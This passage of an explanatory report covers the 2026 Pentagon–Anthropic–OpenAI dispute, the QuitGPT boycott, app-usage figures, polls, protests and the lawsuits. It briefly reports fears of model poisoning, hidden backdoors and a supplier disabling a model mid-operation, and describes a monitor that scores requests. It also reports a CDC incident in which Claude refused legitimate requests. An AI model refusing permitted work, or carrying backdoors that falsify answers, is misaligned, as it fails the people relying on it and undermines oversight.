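The most damaging objection concerns uses the law has not yet addressed, such as the AI analysis of purchased data that worried Amodei. Leaving the choice to elected government in these cases means the Pentagon may go ahead without a legislature's approval. A supplier's limit can delay such uses while lawmakers decide.

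OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning when it added wording on commercial data. Company limits are still a weak substitute for legislation, since a company can drop them at any time, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its ban on military use.

### A system that stops in the middle of an operation

Semafor reported that the Pentagon views AI like any other technology or weapon it buys and thinks the military should decide how to use it. Michael said in early February that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it doing "Department of War things". Officials also told Axios that their dealings with Anthropic had made them worry that the company might raise questions at critical moments. Anthropic denied that it would.

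They most feared that a supplier might withdraw or alter a system while troops depended on it. In a March court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government wrote that Anthropic might try to switch off its technology, or change how the model behaved, before or during combat operations if it felt its red lines were being crossed. Ma reported that Michael also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it deliberately gave false answers or ignored instructions.

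A military planner has good reason to take this risk seriously even with a supplier that has always behaved well, because the planner cannot test a company's future intentions the way engineers test software. If officers rely on a model to track enemy missiles and it stops responding, people may die before anyone can install a replacement.

But at the hearing on 24 March, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, although an audit was under way, S&P Global reported. The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, argued instead that Anthropic might manipulate future updates. Lin asked why "someone questioning the way things work" should arouse suspicion of a kill switch. Anthropic later pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

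OpenAI's arrangement, as the company describes it, may expose the Pentagon more. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack, updates the classifiers and can change what its models refuse, and Altman said it would switch the service off if the government broke the rules. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon knows whether the company could do these things on a classified network without the Pentagon's approval. If it could, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of the technical power that it feared Anthropic having, and was relying on Altman's promise not to use that power over an operation he disliked.

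The Pentagon can reduce the danger without settling which uses a contract may forbid. It can test each update before installing it, require notice before a supplier withdraws, and keep a second model ready. Michael said he wanted every company on the same terms "because I need redundancy". A commander who knows months ahead that one model cannot be used to direct autonomous weapons can arrange to use something else, but can't do so if the supplier objects during the attack. The fear of losing a system mid-operation is therefore a good reason to refuse suppliers a veto over individual operations, but a much weaker reason to refuse limits on whole categories of use, unless those limits are so vague that someone has to interpret them during the operation.

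## The boycott of ChatGPT and the move to Claude

In the days after Altman's announcement, people on Reddit and X shared guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that a Reddit post about the contract drew 30,000 upvotes. An organised boycott called QuitGPT was already running and grew quickly.

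### A campaign older than the deal

QuitGPT began as a protest against political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund-raising group that supports Trump. The organisers called the donations "the spark" in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information. Futurism reported that by mid-February, about two weeks before the Pentagon deal, the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters.

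QuitGPT described its organisers as "democracy activists" worried that AI companies were contributing to authoritarianism in the United States. Some spoke publicly and others stayed anonymous. On their website, they also objected to a résumé-screening tool that the immigration agency ICE runs on an OpenAI model, to advertising in ChatGPT, and to users' emotional dependence on chatbots. The site did not mention the Pentagon. The campaign said it would stop when OpenAI's executives ended all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

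After the deal, the organisers added a demand that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. They also kept their original demand, so new contract wording alone could not have ended the boycott.

The campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions and tell others about the boycott. It recommended small privacy-minded chatbots such as Confer and Lumo, with Claude and Google's Gemini as corporate alternatives. The organisers liked a remark by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman that the best consumer boycotts "are narrow, and they are easy". This boycott is easy to join, though users can also easily return to ChatGPT.

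### Pledges, shares and cancellations

The campaign's count rose to 1.5 million by 1 March, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and passed 2.5 million later that week. By June it was four million, and the organisers gave Psst.org a figure of 4.5 million.

Few of the 2.5 million people the campaign counted may have cancelled a subscription. A footnote on its website defined taking action as having "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org". FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) said the figure included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that by June the campaign was also counting "credible app usage data". The total might therefore count someone three times if they signed the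 pledge, shared a post and deleted the app, and it could include people who had never used ChatGPT.

The organisers gave a much smaller estimate, telling Psst.org that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and that this had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org did not verify either figure, and the second could not be checked against a market price because OpenAI was not publicly traded. If each of those subscribers had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $25 billion around that time, so the loss would have been about 0.2 per cent of revenue.

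### Uninstalls, downloads and reviews

The most quoted figure is an outside estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number. Lee did not publish how many people deleted the app, so the percentage does not show how much of its audience ChatGPT lost.

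Comparing one day with the next is also unreliable. Lee gives the average daily change over the previous 30 days as 9 per cent. Steady growth at that rate would have multiplied uninstalls about thirteenfold in a month, so the daily figures must have swung widely in both directions. A safer comparison is between longer periods. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200 per cent above the level of the previous 30 days, or three times as many.

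The increase in uninstalls lasted beyond the first weekend. In its later report on the year's AI market, Sensor Tower (2026) found that they peaked at roughly 200 per cent above average in the week of 9–15 March, after OpenAI had announced the amendment. The organisers' claim that uninstalls rose "almost 600%" is about twice the largest increase Sensor Tower published.

ChatGPT's downloads changed much less. Lee reports that they rose 14 per cent in the United States on Friday, fell 13 per cent on Saturday and fell another 5 per cent on Sunday. This left Sunday's downloads about 6 per cent below Thursday's. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that a rival firm, Similarweb, instead estimated a rise of almost 4 per cent that Sunday.

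Angry reviews rose fastest. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store increased 775 per cent on Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and rose another 480 per cent on Monday to more than 5,000, which implies about 50 on Friday. The hundredfold rise therefore came from a few thousand people, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

### From a percentage to a share of users

The share of users who deleted the app because of the controversy can be estimated as

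b × r × d / N

where b is the normal number of uninstalls a day, r is the increase above normal (2 for a rise of 200 per cent), d is the number of days, and N is the number of people with the app.

Neither b nor N is public, so the table uses assumed values for both. It is based on 100 million Americans having ChatGPT on their phones and treats Friday 27 February as a normal day. A growing app cannot lose more installations than it gains for long, so daily downloads are a rough ceiling for b. Similarweb estimated 312,210 American downloads of ChatGPT on 1 March, while CapMad's *Claude Accelerates Growth* (2026) gives 124,000 for the next day. The last column applies the 200 per cent increase to all 16 days. Sensor Tower describes that level as the weekly peak, so the column is close to a maximum for the period.

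| Assumed normal uninstalls per day | Extra on 28 February | Extra, 28 February–3 March | Extra, 28 February–15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 147,500 (0.15% of users) | 400,000 (0.4%) | 1.6 million (1.6%) |
| 150,000 | 442,500 (0.44%) | 1.2 million (1.2%) | 4.8 million (4.8%) |
| 300,000 | 885,000 (0.89%) | 2.4 million (2.4%) | 9.6 million (9.6%) |

Under the middle assumption, about one American user in 230 deleted the app on Saturday because of the controversy, and about one in 20 had done so by mid-March. Losing one in 20 users would be serious for any company if those people stayed away.

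Many people who deleted the ChatGPT app may not have stopped using ChatGPT. Deleting the app does not close the account or cancel the subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later. Those who rarely opened it also lost the least by deleting it. Lee's figures show a smaller drop in use than the uninstalls suggest. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday, but was only 2 per cent lower than the week before, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 per cent on Monday.

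### Claude reaches the top of the chart

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store for the first time on Saturday 28 February. It was still first a week later, according to The American Bazaar.

Claude had started climbing the rankings earlier. Sensor Tower ranked it 131st on 30 January, and Digiday reports that it spent most of February in the top 20. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. The advertisements raised Claude's daily users by 11 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

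The dispute still explains the final jump better than anything else. Claude's American downloads rose 37 per cent on the Friday of Trump's ban and 51 per cent on Saturday, doubling in two days. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained 9 per cent over the same period. If people had just become more interested in chatbots that weekend, Gemini should have gained more.

A chart position reflects recent downloads, not the number of people who use an app. Many people already had ChatGPT and didn't need to download it, and Lee estimated that its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. The chart also covers only Apple devices. On Google Play, Claude was fifth and ChatGPT second on Monday 2 March. Lee found that Claude overtook ChatGPT in total American downloads for the first time that day, and CapMad gives the figures as 149,000 for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT.

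Nolan thought the chart suggested that users were switching in protest. Some were, but installing Claude doesn't mean a person has stopped using ChatGPT. A later Sensor Tower report provides better evidence of switching. It found that many Americans who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to move to Claude.

Anthropic published growth rates but no totals. It said free users had increased by more than 60 per cent since January and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. *Anthropic's Claude takes top App Store spot after Trump's federal ban* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that paying subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. Mike Krieger, a senior Anthropic executive, then announced that more than a million people were signing up every day. Signing up is free, so many of those people may have tried Claude only once.

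Card payments support the claim about subscribers, but they suggest that much of the growth came before the deal. The analysis firm Indagari studied card payments for TechCrunch, covering about 28 million American consumers. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that the firm found record numbers of new Claude subscribers, with especially strong growth between January and February. The growth continued into early March.

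### The rest of 2026

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in early March to 1.2 billion by September. Those totals are worldwide, so the number of American users could have fallen, but the growth rules out the collapse that QuitGPT had hoped for when it wrote "We can push OpenAI over the edge".

Claude kept most of its new audience too. According to a Similarweb study described in Rijo's (2026) *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April and have been between 947 million and 969 million since May. Monthly users of the mobile apps reached 157 million in August, up from 9.1 million a year earlier. According to Appfigures' *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and slipped to 18 million in May, but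 app revenue still set a record in May.

Anthropic's March announcements include no weekly total to compare with OpenAI's, so comparing the two products requires outside estimates that cover both. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for May, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the research firm Graphite's estimates for September.

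| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, web and apps, May | 1.1 billion | 245 million | Tech Newsday |
| Share of AI assistant users, May | 46.4% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Gross app-store revenue, May | $287 million | $92 million | Appfigures |
| Monthly website visits per visitor, August | 11.9 | 8.6 | Rijo |
| Share of sessions on six chatbots, September | more than 81% | less than 10% | EconoTimes |

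ChatGPT's share differs greatly between the two estimates because Sensor Tower counts people, while Graphite counts each time someone opens a chatbot. A person who opens ChatGPT 20 times a month and Claude once counts as one user of each, but 20 of the 21 sessions go to ChatGPT. Many more people had therefore started using Claude than had made it a habit. Those who used Claude were unusually willing to pay. In November, Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) put the Claude app's user count at 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and its revenue at 21.8 per cent of ChatGPT's.

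### Other reasons for the shift

ChatGPT had been losing market share for months before the disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic became public. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* dates the decline from September 2025. Digiday cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of American use among seven chatbot apps fell from 57 to 42 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. Google's Gemini gained 12 points in that time, and Anthropic's Claude gained 2.5. Sensor Tower attributes much of Gemini's growth to its place on Android phones.

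Claude's share of the American market then grew faster, reaching nearly 14 per cent in May on Sensor Tower's broader measure, up from 4.4 per cent a year earlier. The dispute probably helped, since it brought Claude weeks of free publicity and gave people a reason to try it. But the website's growth from January to April also followed the Super Bowl advertisements and several new products, including a tool that made switching easier by importing a user's memories from another chatbot.

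Similarweb found that paid advertising brought in 0.46 per cent of visits to Claude's website, while almost three-quarters came directly. These figures do not show whether the dispute or the advertisements drew people to Claude, because someone who sees a television commercial and types in the address counts as a direct visitor. Similarweb also found that 45 per cent of new users were still active after six months, up from 25 per cent. Its data end in August, so the six-month figure cannot yet cover people who joined in March.

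New models had a clearer effect on OpenAI than the boycott did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI's annualised revenue jumped 35 per cent in part of one quarter, after GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026. The newspaper called the start of OpenAI's year "sluggish". It is hard to blame the boycott for that slow start, because Graphite's figures show that ChatGPT's sessions had been flat since July 2025. Sessions began to rise again in the month GPT-5.6 came out.

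Anthropic's income depends mainly on businesses. Its annualised revenue grew from about $19 billion in early March to $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. People spent $92 million in Claude's apps in May, which is about $1.1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of that month's annualised revenue, though this excludes subscriptions bought on the website. Companies had also been moving towards Anthropic long before February. Digiday cites spending data from the payments firm Ramp showing that 56 per cent of organisations buying generative AI used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI's share fell only slightly, to 84 per cent. Most of these companies had added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI.

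### Public opinion

Online opinion of OpenAI fell more than opinion of Anthropic rose. Digiday reports scores from Pulsar, a firm that analyses online discussion, for how positive posts were about each company. Between 20 February and 4 March, OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 to 49.3 out of 100, while Anthropic's rose from 61.2 to 63.9. People who post about AI companies are not a representative sample of the public, so the polls are a better guide to what Americans thought.

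The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which took place on 25 February, before Trump's order and OpenAI's deal. Rocco's *New Poll* (2026) describes a second Morning Consult survey, conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, had criticised OpenAI's surveillance wording. A third survey is Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

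| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults, ±2 points | Should companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% allow restrictions, 29% full access |
| Morning Consult, 25 February | Those aware of the dispute | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach or necessary for national security? | 50% overreach, 35% necessary |
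| Rocco, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults, ±2 points | Should decisions to use lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% agree |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters, ±2.6 points | Who should decide if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% the company, 23% a compromise, 17% the military |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Same voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |

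Most voters who took a side supported limits, but the poll's wording favoured Anthropic. Change Research told voters that the company's rules limited military uses "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth believed AI companies must support national defence "without conditions". It left out the Pentagon's argument that it wanted only lawful uses and that elected leaders should decide among them. Answers to the question about human judgment don't show which side voters favoured, because the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons also requires human judgment.

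Opinion was also poorly informed at first. On 25 February, 56 per cent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot.

Change Research's poll results contradict its claim that support for Anthropic held across party lines. Democrats favoured Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 per cent to 4 and independents by 60 to 17, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62 to 14. In a poll two weeks earlier, Republicans aware of the dispute were nearly evenly divided over penalising Anthropic, with 44 per cent calling it necessary and 39 per cent calling it overreach. Trump attacked the company between the two polls, which may have hardened Republican opinion against it. The second poll also named Hegseth in its question, which could have made Republicans appear more opposed to Anthropic even if none had changed their minds.

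None of these published results covers what Americans thought of OpenAI's agreement. Someone could side with Anthropic against Hegseth and still consider OpenAI's terms acceptable, or object to both companies working for the military.

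## Street protests in San Francisco, London and Washington

Far fewer people protested in the street than joined the boycott. The largest demonstration, in London, drew a few hundred people, and its organisers had called it weeks before OpenAI made its deal. The protests against the contract itself were smaller. They consisted of chalk messages and a rally in San Francisco, and a display of robot signs in Washington.

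### Chalk outside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first messages appeared outside Anthropic's headquarters in downtown San Francisco on the morning of Friday 27 February, before Trump banned the company's products and before OpenAI had a deal. People had chalked dozens of thank-yous around the block, along with American flags, "God loves Anthropic" and a Nelson Mandela quote about courage. By early afternoon, only faint outlines were left. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, could not find out who wrote them, and nobody at Anthropic would comment.

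That evening, chalk messages appeared at OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district, apparently shortly after Altman announced the agreement, according to a second report by Mission Local (2026). One person wrote "Show the contract", and another wrote "Don't help the government spy on Americans". Someone drew a red line that appeared to run around the entire building, a reference to the red lines that OpenAI said it shared with Anthropic. The writers were again unknown. *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026), from the photo agency Snappr News, dates the first messages a day later, to Saturday evening. Both dates fall before the amendment of 2 March.

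On Monday morning, hours before OpenAI announced the amendment, messages that seemed meant for arriving employees covered the pavement. Gold lists "Where are your redlines?" and "You must speak up" among them. The Atlantic described a handful of people kneeling to write that day. Two of their messages were "Change the contract please" and "Please no legal mass surveillance", the second of which referred to the main weakness of the February wording.

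### QuitGPT's rally on 3 March

QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, called a rally for 4 to 6 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (Farrell, 2026). OpenAI had announced the new surveillance wording the night before.

Estimates of the turnout vary almost threefold. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put it at about three dozen, Landymore's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* at some fifty, Snappr News at 50 to 75, and the photographer Hunter's *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026) at around one hundred. People can come and go over two hours, so each count may be accurate for a different moment. Even the highest is tiny compared with the 1.5 million supporters the campaign had claimed two days earlier. It is also not clearly larger than the turnout in February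 2024, when, according to Landymore, dozens of activists gathered at OpenAI's entrance after the company dropped its ban on military uses.

Protesters chanted "Quit your job!" at the building and chalked the same words on the street. Security guards kept them off OpenAI's property, Local News Matters (2026) reported. Some employees watched from a second-floor gym.

The protesters came for different reasons. River Bellamy, a software engineer, told Platformer that he was most concerned about the government's attempt to crush Anthropic and thought OpenAI was complicit, though OpenAI had publicly opposed the supply-chain designation. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate group, had not followed the contract closely but had previously worried about data centres' use of water and electricity. Rick Girling, a retired teacher, objected to billionaires who answer to nobody, and other protesters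 handed out a petition to tax them. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". Most of the people Platformer's reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were devoted users of Claude.

Protesters remained sceptical after the amendment. Niki Dupuis, a San Francisco resident, told Local News Matters that nothing she had seen about the deal gave her confidence that OpenAI's red lines were as strict as Anthropic's. Milliken said that "actions always speak louder than words". They had good reason to be sceptical about autonomous weapons, since the amendment did not change that clause.

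OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment. In a statement carried by Local News Matters, the company said the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting them, an argument that does not address the complaint about the agreement's terms.

### The San Francisco march of 21 March

A different group, Stop the AI Race, marched through San Francisco on Saturday 21 March, from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. According to its event page, the group had a single demand, that the head of each company publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other laboratory does the same. This had already been the group's main demand at a protest outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, so it did not come from the Pentagon dispute.

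*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television station's report, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens". The event page lists 189 attendees, but that figure comes from registrations. According to Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called the march "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". Another participant, Guido Reichstadter, had earlier held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic.

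### The London march of 28 February

The London march took place the day after OpenAI's announcement, but it was planned weeks earlier and was not a response to the deal, although Landymore mentions it in an article about the anger that followed. By 5 February, 92 people had signed up on the event page of PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. That was more than three weeks before Altman announced the deal, and also before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

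PauseAI's British branch organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on harm from existing AI products, and Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) also names Mad Youth Organise. The marchers met at noon at OpenAI's London office, near King's Cross station, and walked past the offices of Meta and Google. The sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, listed a church as the end point, with free food and a discussion of what marchers wanted a world with AI to look like.

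PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak and reports Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion at the end. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong, because organisers seldom undercount their own march. A few hundred was still far more than the few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

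PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause "in principle", meaning they would stop if everyone else did and independent auditors checked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would, so the group was pressing Altman and Amodei. PauseAI's press release on the day did not mention the Pentagon. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Real Media describes the marchers as opposed to unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not to AI itself.

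There is no sign that the deal drew extra people at the last minute. Transformer's reporter had expected the dispute to come up in every conversation, but the marchers she asked had not been following it. They talked about data centres, water and the copying of artists' work. One early speaker, Irina Tavera of PauseAI, did bring up the dispute and warned about autonomous weapons. Neither PauseAI's release nor Transformer's account includes a response from OpenAI.

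### Washington: robot signs and a sit-in

Much less is known about the protest on Friday 6 March on the National Mall, the long park in front of the US Capitol. The public record is mainly news photographs and their captions. The AFP picture in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026) shows robot-shaped signs planted in the ground, and the caption describes them as a protest against OpenAI's decision to let the Pentagon use its technology. A second agency's caption, which The Intercept printed in September, refers to "killer robots" and the Pentagon contract. Neither caption names an organiser or gives a turnout, and a few people could have set up the display.

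The statement OpenAI gave Reuters the next day was about Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation, not the signs.

By the time QuitGPT came to Washington in August, it had returned to its original subject, the political influence of AI companies. On 10 August, more than 30 student activists gathered at OpenAI's lobbying office near the White House after a training session run by QuitGPT, the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group) and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. One sign read "OpenAI Bought My Senator". The activists occupied the lobby for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Common Dreams and Wilkins, 2026).

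### Three aims, and three views of Anthropic

| Protest | Organiser | Main demand | Attitude to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk at OpenAI, from 27 February to 2 March | Unknown | Publish or change the contract; no spying on Americans | Unknown, though others (or the same people) chalked praise at its offices |
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble | A conditional pause; public control over AI | PauseAI made the same demand of Amodei as of Altman |
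| San Francisco, 3 March | QuitGPT | No AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance; an end to political donations | The campaign listed Claude as an alternative to ChatGPT |
| Washington, 6 March | Unknown | Opposition to OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Unknown |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Stop the AI Race | A conditional pause | Critical: the march began at its headquarters |

OpenAI could in principle have satisfied the critics who wanted it to change the contract, since publishing a text with firm limits on surveillance would have met most of the demands written in chalk. Many of these critics treated Anthropic as the example to follow.

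Keeping AI out of war altogether is a much bigger demand, because no contract wording can meet it while OpenAI supplies the Pentagon. It also applies to Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using in Iran that week. Platformer pointed out that Anthropic had also recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for swarms of autonomous drones. Yet none of the protesters Platformer quoted on 3 March held this against the company. Someone who chants "we don't want a robot war" but uses Claude is either objecting to OpenAI's terms or unaware of Anthropic's military work.

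Those who want a pause have little reason to prefer either OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies would still have been developing the systems that PauseAI and Stop the AI Race want stopped, even if OpenAI had cancelled the contract on 1 March. Krueger hoped to bring all these people into a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer's reporter doubted that one existed and thought the crowd looked more like "the first draft" of a movement.

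### What the protests changed

OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the amendment by the evening of Monday 2 March. The rally, the robot signs and the later San Francisco march came afterwards, so they cannot have caused it. The London march took place before the agreement, but its organisers had different demands.

The protesters who chalked messages on the pavement wanted protection against legal surveillance, which the amendment partly provided. They also asked to see the contract, but that request went unmet. Altman explained on X that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear, Axios reported. He did not say whose focus he meant, and lawyers, customers and OpenAI's own staff were raising the same objection as the protesters that weekend. The chalk messages may have added to the pressure on employees who walked past them, but nobody has shown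 that they affected the negotiations.

There is even less evidence that the later protests changed the contract. Platformer wrote that week that OpenAI was reportedly back in talks with the Pentagon to add more safeguards. If those talks took place, they did not produce the ban on killer robots that the protesters wanted. In September, The Intercept still described the deal as allowing any use the government deems legal.

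The dispute may have helped the protest groups more than they influenced the contract. It gave QuitGPT a cause that people could understand from a headline, and protesters on 3 March exchanged contact details before leaving. Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, so the subject could help such groups recruit. But they face wealthy opponents, as political committees that favour the AI industry had raised almost $200 million by early March, more than twice as much as those that want regulation.

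## Whether the deal calmed the dispute: courts, other companies and Congress

Altman said he had hurried the agreement to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. OpenAI also said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to "try to resolve things with Anthropic". The published contract language does not oblige the Pentagon to do either. By December 2026 the Pentagon had classified agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Google and other companies, but it was still in court with Anthropic.

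### Two designations, two lawsuits

The conflict grew in the week after the deal. On 3 March Hegseth followed up his post on X with two formal findings against Anthropic. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10, a 2010 provision that lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the sensitive systems the military uses for intelligence, command and weapons. The other relied on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. By 6 March the department's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

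Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 9 March the company challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It also challenged the section 4713 designation that day in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

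By then the dispute had spread well beyond the military. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how civilian agencies carried out Trump's order. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week.

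### Why Lin ruled against the Pentagon

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Justice Department appealed a week later, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, gave the department until 30 April to set out its reasons, according to 1News' *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026). Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

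The government justified the measures solely with a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". By August the government had retreated from the backdoor claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

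The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access Claude after deployment or see what the military asks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each request, but it cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This account is better evidence than thezvi's description of a Claude Gov with filters that could block requests. It also means that Anthropic's two exceptions were only contract terms, which the company had no technical way to enforce.

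Without the technical argument, the government was left with the claim that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. Lin held that punishing a company for such criticism violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by imposing the penalties without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

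She found that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252 either. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The secretary must also decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The record did not show which alternatives the Pentagon had considered, and the Pentagon admitted procedural errors.

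The government's other main example was a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests. The CDC had been using the public version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

Lin did not accept every claim. She ruled for the government on one separation-of-powers argument, and for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she still gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

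Michael's memo also matters for other companies, because its first reason for the rising risk was that Anthropic had demanded terms restricting the department "beyond what is in the law". On the date of the memo, Michael was settling the new surveillance wording with Altman. OpenAI reads that wording as a ban on using purchased data to track Americans, and much of that tracking is lawful. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of term it called a security risk when Anthropic demanded it. The two decisions are consistent only if Pentagon lawyers read the OpenAI wording as adding little to existing law, or if the Pentagon punished Anthropic mainly for other reasons.

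### Why the appeals court ruled the other way

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to pause the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that all three judges issued the order, including Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented.

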